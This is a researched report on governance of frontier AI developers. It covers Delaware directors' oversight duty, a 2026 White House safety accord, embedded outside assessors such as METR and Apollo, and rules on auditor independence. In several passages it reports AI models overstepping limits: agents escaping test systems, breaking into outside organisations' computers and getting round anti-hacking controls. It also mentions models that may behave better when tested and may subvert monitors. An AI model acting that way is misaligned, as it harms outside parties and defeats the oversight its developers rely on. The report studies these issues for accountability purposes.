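OpenAI could ignore its well-being council without breaking any law, and the council's members had no legal duty to stop a harmful product. In Delaware, however, shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company's most serious risks, though these suits rarely succeed. Directors of six AI companies have also been under a political commitment since 29 September 2026, when their executives agreed with President Trump that a committee of each board would oversee model safety.

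### From illegal kickbacks to contaminated ice cream

In 1994 federal prosecutors charged Caremark, an American healthcare company, with paying doctors to refer patients to it. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. Before the case, Delaware directors mostly didn't have to look for wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in 1996 and wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. He also warned that a claim that directors had failed in this duty was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on.

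The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's rule ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties because employees didn't file the reports on suspicious transactions that federal law requires. The court held that directors can breach the duty of oversight by failing to set up any reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring its warnings. Either way, the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance programme and the directors received regular reports on it, even though employees had used it badly.

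The court classed this breach as disloyalty rather than carelessness. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, as most do, but not for disloyalty.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty look more enforceable. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries gave people listeria, a bacterial infection, and three of them died. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing the subject. Managers had seen positive tests for listeria, but the board's minutes recorded no report of them. Blue Bell pointed out that government inspectors visited its plants, but the Delaware Supreme Court said the inspections didn't mean the directors were paying attention. The court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream. The case settled for $60 million.

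Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety, and after the first crash it relied on management's assurances that the plane was safe. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue claims that the directors had no system for overseeing safety and that they ignored a warning. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle.

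In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. They must gather information and pass serious warnings upwards. Five weeks later, the same judge dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings they received.

The McDonald's ruling could matter to AI companies because their executives usually hear about a dangerous test result long before directors do. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right and the executives acted in bad faith, shareholders could in principle sue them as well as the directors.

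### An AI developer that ignores its incident reports

Tamarack, a fictional AI developer incorporated in Delaware, has eight directors and no safety committee. Before each quarterly meeting, the directors receive a two-page list of incidents. The March list has three attempts by AI agents to escape a closed test system. The June list has 11, including one in which an agent reached the internet. The minutes show no discussion of either list. In August, an agent breaks into a pharmacy chain's computers, and Tamarack pays $400 million in compensation.

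A shareholder who wants to sue would first ask for the board's minutes and papers. Since 2025 Delaware has mostly limited these requests to formal records, so the shareholder probably wouldn't see an alarmed message from one engineer to another. The claim also belongs to Tamarack, and directors normally decide whether a company sues. To sue anyway, the shareholder would need specific facts showing that at least four of the eight directors couldn't make this decision fairly, for instance because they would probably have to pay damages themselves.

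A court would be unlikely to find that Tamarack's directors had made no effort just because they lacked a committee, since they had a way to learn about incidents, even if it was crude. The lists put them at much greater legal risk. An agent had already reached the internet in June, and a judge could infer from the minutes, which don't mention it, that the directors knew about the problem and chose to do nothing.

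A paragraph in those minutes might protect the directors from liability if it recorded that they had asked the head of security about the June list and accepted a plan to rebuild the test system by October. They would then have responded to the warning, and a court wouldn't punish them because the plan was too slow. The law therefore gives directors a good reason to read incident reports and ask questions, but much less reason to ask the hard follow-up question, and their lawyers know how to write minutes that make them look attentive.

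### Why most of these suits fail

In an attack discovered in December 2020, hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and used its updates to reach its customers. Shareholders sued the directors. A board committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board on the subject for more than two years. The Court of Chancery found the oversight poor but dismissed the case in 2022 because it saw no bad faith.

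Shareholders also couldn't point to a law that SolarWinds had broken, which helped its directors. Delaware judges have mostly applied the duty of oversight to companies that broke the law or neglected safety rules, and they are reluctant to extend it to business risks. In 2009 the court threw out similar claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages. This reluctance is sensible, because nearly every disaster looks foreseeable afterwards, and directors who had to pay for each one would avoid useful risks or refuse the job.

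This is awkward for AI, because a company can release a very dangerous model without clearly breaking any law. Even if directors knew the risk was high, they could argue that they made a business decision that turned out badly.

The duty protects people outside the company only indirectly. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so the money from the Boeing settlement went to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims. These suits are about the company's own losses, such as fines, compensation and cancelled orders. If an AI model did $100 billion of damage and its developer could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt, almost none of the other $95 billion would count as a loss in such a suit.

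Public benefit corporation law changes this less than its name suggests. Directors must weigh the interests of outsiders, but those outsiders still can't sue them over the balance they strike. Delaware also lets the company protect directors from paying damages for a bad balance if they have no conflict of interest. Directors still have the ordinary duty of oversight, and a shareholder doesn't need 2% of the shares to enforce it. A court might find it easier to call safety "mission critical" at Anthropic, whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI, or at OpenAI, whose directors must consider only the mission on safety questions. No court is known to have ruled on this.

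### Suits against AI companies' directors

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors and executives went on trial in Delaware. Shareholders accused them of letting the company violate a government privacy order and wanted them to repay Meta about $8 billion in fines and costs. The two sides settled for $190 million on the second day. The same year, Google's parent company, Alphabet, settled a suit about its antitrust problems by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance.

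Both companies build advanced AI, but neither suit was about AI. The shareholders in both cases could point to a law or order that the company had allegedly broken. No publicly known suit accuses directors of failing to oversee a dangerous model.

The Hugging Face break-in led to a class action against OpenAI itself. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs' lawyers rely on a California law against computer intrusion and argue that OpenAI is still to blame even if its agents acted autonomously. If OpenAI loses this case or the one California has brought, shareholders could point to both a financial loss and a broken law.

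Shareholders might still not sue. OpenAI's Foundation, Microsoft, other investors and staff hold most of the company's shares, and they have little wish to fight the board in public. Anthropic may soon have many more shareholders, because in September 2026 it was preparing to list on the stock market. Basu reports that Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning would make it hard for its directors to argue that safety was a side issue.

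Companies can also leave Delaware. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Texas has since allowed listed companies to set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing this kind of suit.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework and explain which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow it, but they don't have to create a board committee. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

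The part of SB 53 most useful to directors is a less well-known requirement that each large developer give employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The developer must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, although directors don't see reports that accuse them. This is close to a compulsory version of the reporting system in the Delaware cases. A director who received four such reports in a year and did nothing would have trouble claiming ignorance. If the company violated SB 53, shareholders could also point to a broken law, which the SolarWinds shareholders could not do.

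New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union has the most detailed rules on who does what inside a company, in the code of practice that goes with its AI Act. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by the European Commission's digital department, explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities:

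- Risk oversight means supervising the whole process. The code's examples include a risk or audit committee of the board.
- Risk ownership belongs to the managers whose work creates the risk.
- Risk support and monitoring belongs to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or products.
- Risk assurance means checking that the process works, for instance through internal auditors.

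The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, a requirement that OpenAI's part-time committee might struggle to meet. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. But the AI Act itself is binding, and a company that doesn't follow the code must show in some other way that it complies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

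### Four layers and five deadlines

The United States has no comparable federal law, but on 29 September 2026 six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is about a page long. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes their premise: "We believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

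*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that problems are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

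The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Layer | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
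| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The wording is weakest on the directors' role. In the White House statement, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the signatories "committed" to minimum standards, but each company only "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" to review compliance. One such meeting is also much less than the continuing oversight in the September text.

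OpenAI is the only signatory known to have a board committee devoted to AI safety, and that committee belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the company's. Alphabet could use the risk and compliance committee it agreed to create in 2025. Meta has an independent privacy committee because a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required one. Nvidia has the audit committee that stock exchanges require. Anthropic had no designated risk committee in 2025, and it's unclear whether it or SpaceX has one now. A company could meet the January date by adding AI safety to the agenda of its audit committee, though the members may have expertise in accounting and know very little about AI models.

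### A common standard without penalties

The best argument for the accord is that six competitors accepted the same structure, including Meta, which had turned down the European code. Few developers had board-level oversight of risk in 2025. If all six keep their promises, directors will hear from an auditor as well as from executives who want to launch a product. Duball reports that Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

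The accord could also have legal effects that its text doesn't mention. Once an outside auditor has told a board committee in writing that a safeguard doesn't work, directors who do nothing are in the same position as Tamarack's board after the June list. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it might face a claim that it misled its customers. Neither effect is certain, but neither would depend on continued White House support for the accord.

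Leading developers had already made a shared promise to the Biden administration in 2023 to test their systems before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Companies' disclosures since then suggest that they have kept such promises unevenly. The accord is new in covering auditors and directors as well as tests.

Critics' main objection is that a company faces no penalty for breaking its promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but, as Stan points out, none for finishing an audit. Their controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", a term nobody has defined, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Some of the promises also describe what companies already do. Deutscher notes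 that the leading developers had controls against hacking before the accord, and that the model behind the Hugging Face breach got around one of them.

The structure resembles the one American law has imposed on listed companies' accounts since the Enron scandal, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of directors. But financial auditors apply shared accounting rules, a public body inspects them, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. AI audits have no equivalent of these safeguards yet. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, which would at least make different companies' audits comparable.

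Trump defended self-policing by saying that models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. That argument is weak because METR's staff already work inside Anthropic. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants "robust legal liability" and regulation instead, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' race. Liability would also strengthen the directors' duty, since shareholders would have more to sue over if a company had to pay for more of the harm it caused.

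The signatories disagree on how much remains to be done. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. The text leaves room for later laws. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, and has commissioned a report that will cover model control and accountability. Its deadline is in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the board committees are due to have met.

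## Outside assessors working inside AI companies, 2026

Six companies promised the White House that they would hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026. Two of them had already let assessors work inside the company. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

### Why testing the finished model comes too late

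Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what this misses. A company's staff may use a model for months before release, and a model with unintended goals could use that time to interfere with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs and on how staff respond to alerts, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. A model that notices it is being tested may also behave better than usual. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face break-in.

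An embedded assessment can start from a developer's beliefs about its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will check at OpenAI: training didn't reward models for subverting their controls, tough tests don't provoke subversion, models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo needs company records to find out what models did during internal use, so OpenAI is supplying unreleased models, saved versions from different points in training, training data and the behaviour its monitors have flagged. Apollo's staff can also run their own tests and question some OpenAI researchers.

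### Who gets in and what they can publish

| Assessor and company | What it examines | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and the speed of its research | METR's conclusions, with redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR's findings, with redactions |
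| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings as the work goes on |

(Reinforcement learning is training by reward, in which a model tries a task many times and gets a score for each attempt.)

Anthropic's terms are more generous. The company gave six METR staff equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

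On 12 September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its arrangement is not comparable. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many old test transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make it harder to pass off a narrow assessment as a broad one.

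OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its protocols for all four assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. Some of this caution is reasonable, because METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, when attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company might still prefer to keep its secrets on its own machines.

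Assessors have a harder time talking to staff at OpenAI. If an employee the company hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

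Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weekends in October, Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If the logs are outside its agreed access and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can only tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but also from accurate employee accounts that lack documentary proof.

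OpenAI can ask for redactions and for a delay before publication. In principles it published in September, it asked assessors to give it time to fix problems first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly allow this time, because criminals could exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it. A delay makes more sense for a faulty filter than for a finding that a company rushed its tests, because the company can't undo the rushed testing, and customers might want to know about it before they use the model.

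The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A finding about a model like the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in would therefore stay private. But Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. This gives the committee, which has no known staff, a source of information other than the managers it oversees. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

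Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and METR took none from Anthropic for its first long assessment there. The companies cover the computing costs. Goodfire is a less clear case because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

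### What METR found at Anthropic

Collecting transcripts for METR to read led Anthropic to a security incident it had missed, before METR had published anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting the transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic might eventually have found this incident without METR's involvement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed the discovery, of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

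Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that, as of July, its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR reviewed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do that much damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is worrying because the main reason for believing the models are safe gets weaker as they become more capable.

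The METR reviewers, who had read the internal version of Anthropic's report, called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than public readers would have concluded.

Anthropic engaged the reviewers before the October announcement, and they worked only from the internal report, without the new embedded access. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but didn't, and it made no redactions, though METR made some minor changes after hearing its comments. So a company can get quite severe criticism just by showing competent outsiders the full version of a document it has already written, which takes much less effort than embedding them in the company.

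The longer assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, did need deep access. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

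Both figures are very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. An index of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company had privately put its central estimate just below two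 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Nothing Anthropic published was false, but it would have left readers less concerned than the company's own researchers were.

METR could report this difference despite Anthropic's heavy redactions. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked the company to explain the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't share the redacted information with the committee because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The reason is fairly good, since a safety-minded company shouldn't publish ways to speed up AI research. But Anthropic could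 have offered to let a few MPs or officials read the evidence in confidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

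Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, so at least some of METR's access went through him. He said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job.

The three answered each accusation in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They wrote that the break-in inquiry had no precedent, that OpenAI was still working out its policies as the inquiry went on, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people could keep checking it for bad intentions. He wrote that board members and top executives knew about these talks and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

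Wang's case had nothing to do with METR. An executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but they didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and said she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking material for an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

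It isn't publicly clear which of Korbak's messages OpenAI objected to, or whether any written rule forbade them when he sent them. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, even from friendly outsiders, and good intentions don't entitle an employee to share them. But if the rules were unfinished, firing people is a harsh way to show other employees where the limits are. The three wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal a month earlier.

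They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside assessors much less access. OpenAI signed with METR about five weeks later, so the worst of this didn't happen. The access was narrower than Altman had promised, but nobody outside the company can say whether the dispute contributed to that. The three had asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's list of approved employees is clear, but after the October firings, an employee who isn't on it would need some courage to approach an assessor.

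### Who counts as an auditor

The accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what makes that person independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the safeguards it is now judging, or agree on a scope that excludes the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and an independent check on the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain customers from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

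METR would do well on some of these tests and badly on others. It doesn't take Anthropic's money, and donors had committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, so it can risk losing a company's goodwill. But METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and also thinks METR has too few staff for the job. Anthropic's criteria rule out assessors who own its shares or depend on it, but don't cover friendship. The field is small, so a strict rule on friendship might exclude many of the people who understand the models. Balesni, for instance, was a founding member of Apollo Research before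 he joined OpenAI.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, has a more basic objection to the word "auditing". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to pass them. If Cotra is right, an accredited auditor with a checklist could produce a polished report that means little. It would be better to publish the evidence and let other researchers debate it, which is hard when the company has redacted most of it.

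### After a bad finding

An embedded assessor who finds something alarming a week before a launch can tell the company and later the public, but no known agreement gives an assessor the right to delay the launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

Transluce has narrower access at OpenAI than METR has at Anthropic, but OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage: Transluce can go to a committee of directors with the power to hold back a release. It is unclear whether METR has a similar route to Anthropic's directors. The ideal arrangement would combine METR's level of access with a route to a committee like OpenAI's.

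The companies can also end these arrangements, which a bank can't do with its resident examiners. Anthropic would face consequences for ending METR's access, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly promised ongoing access and the accord requires some outside evaluator. It could avoid most of those consequences by keeping the assessors and gradually limiting what they see, through restrictions that each sound reasonable. Assessors' right to publish what a company refused them, which Transluce has secured, is probably the best protection against this, because it lets outsiders notice the restrictions while the assessors are still working at the company.

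## Choosing members, securing independence and giving access to information

A company that sets up an oversight body must decide what the body is for, who sits on it and what information its members can see. Schuett and colleagues examined these choices in 2023, and several proposals from 2026 go further, mostly on money and access. Research on company directors and paid auditors is also useful, though little of it concerns safety and none concerns AI.

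### Five design choices and some newer plans

Schuett and colleagues sort the choices in setting up an ethics board into responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They list six jobs for the board: advising the directors, overseeing releases, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethics principles and hearing from whistleblowers. They find the whistleblower role very promising but think a company could easily get it wrong. An extra layer of review can also backfire if other teams check less carefully because they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

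Their firmest advice is that a committee with enough time and expertise should usually pick the first members, and that removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason. Procedural rules also matter, because a board that can hold an urgent meeting only when the company asks for one is of little use in an emergency.

"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" (2023) doesn't offer a template, on the grounds that most choices depend on the company, and it leaves open who should oversee a powerful ethics board. It also suggests letting an ethics board appoint some of the company's directors, which is close to what Anthropic announced for its Long-Term Benefit Trust five months later.

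*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine whole companies, not just their models. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, avoid depending on one client for much of their income, and wait before joining a company they had audited. Miles Brundage was one of the nine members who resigned from Axon's ethics board.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor who can only report isn't enough. It proposes placing a supervisor inside each company with the power to stop certain training runs and releases, paid from a fund to which all the companies contribute. It judges the supervisor's independence by who can fire them and who pays their pension, and it regards a stop power that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's safety committee does fairly well by that standard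 because of its two formal delays. Switzerland's bank supervisor is a warning, because it used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed plan for funding evaluators. The law would require companies to pay fees into a fund, and the fund's administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. The plan is meant to stop companies from shopping for a favorable evaluator, as banks could before 2008 when one credit rating agency didn't give them the top rating.

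No AI company works under such a system yet, but some American states have begun to move towards one. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly audits by auditors who are financially independent of them. In September 2026, California passed a law that lets the state approve verification organisations but doesn't require developers to hire one.

### Who counts as independent

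Stock exchanges have had to define independence precisely. NYSE (2026) requires most companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange to have a majority of independent directors. The board must decide for itself that each of them has no "material relationship" with the company, and some ties rule a director out automatically:

- The director worked for the company in the past three years, or a close relative was an executive there.
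- The director or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the past three years, not counting directors' fees and pensions.
- The director or a close relative has certain ties to the company's auditor.
- The director or a close relative was an executive at a second company while one of this company's executives helped to set pay there.
- The director works for a business that paid the company, or received from it, more than $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue in a year, whichever is greater. The same applies if a close relative is an executive of the business.

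These rules test whether directors are independent from management, so owning shares, even a lot of them, doesn't disqualify anyone. That makes sense if the worry is that executives will overpay themselves, but it is a poor test of independence on AI safety, because a director with $50 million in shares has much the same reason as the chief executive to want a product launched.

The rules also do not cover many customers. A software business with $300 million in revenue might build its only product on one developer's models and pay that developer $5 million a year. The NYSE limit would be $6 million, so the head of the business could be an independent director of the developer. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* If the developer had $20 billion in annual revenue,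 the limit would be $1 billion. Several of OpenAI's directors run businesses that are its customers.

Gifts to universities and charities don't count as payments under the NYSE's automatic test of director independence. A listed company has to disclose large gifts, but only when one of its directors is an executive of the organisation that receives them. A professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's donations could therefore pass the test without any disclosure, though the board is supposed to consider such ties.

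Advisers' hopes of a future role at the company are even harder to write rules about, and some advisers at Salesforce and Meta later took jobs or board seats at those companies.

Friendships and shared opinions can also weaken evaluators' independence. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same circles and think alike about which risks matter, which could produce a "monoculture". Rules about shares and salaries don't address this. Recruiting evaluators from other fields, such as medicine or disability rights, would probably help more.

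### What happens when companies choose their own checkers

The best evidence on paid reviewers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must hire auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a technical agency repeat about 20% of the readings without notice. In the second year, they also tied these auditors' pay to accuracy.

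Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit, often with a figure just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from picking more honest people. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

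Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. A firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for cheating. Those rules achieved little while the plants chose and paid their auditors.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Pollution is also easy to remeasure, whereas a more accurate instrument can't settle a disagreement between two teams about whether a model would deceive its users.

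Research on directors is less conclusive because companies usually aren't assigned their boards at random. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, looked at the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, chief executives were paid more, and poor performance had less effect on whether they lost their jobs. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office predicted good oversight better than the usual count of independent directors. But *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of later work, describes conflicting findings, and some researchers think friendly directors help a chief executive plan for the long term.

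Whether a director joined before or after the chief executive took office is only a rough guide to that director's loyalty. Nearly all of OpenAI's directors joined after Sam Altman became chief executive, which by this measure counts against their independence. The same measure would count against the four directors elected by Anthropic's trust, because they joined while Dario Amodei was in charge, even though the trustees chose them.

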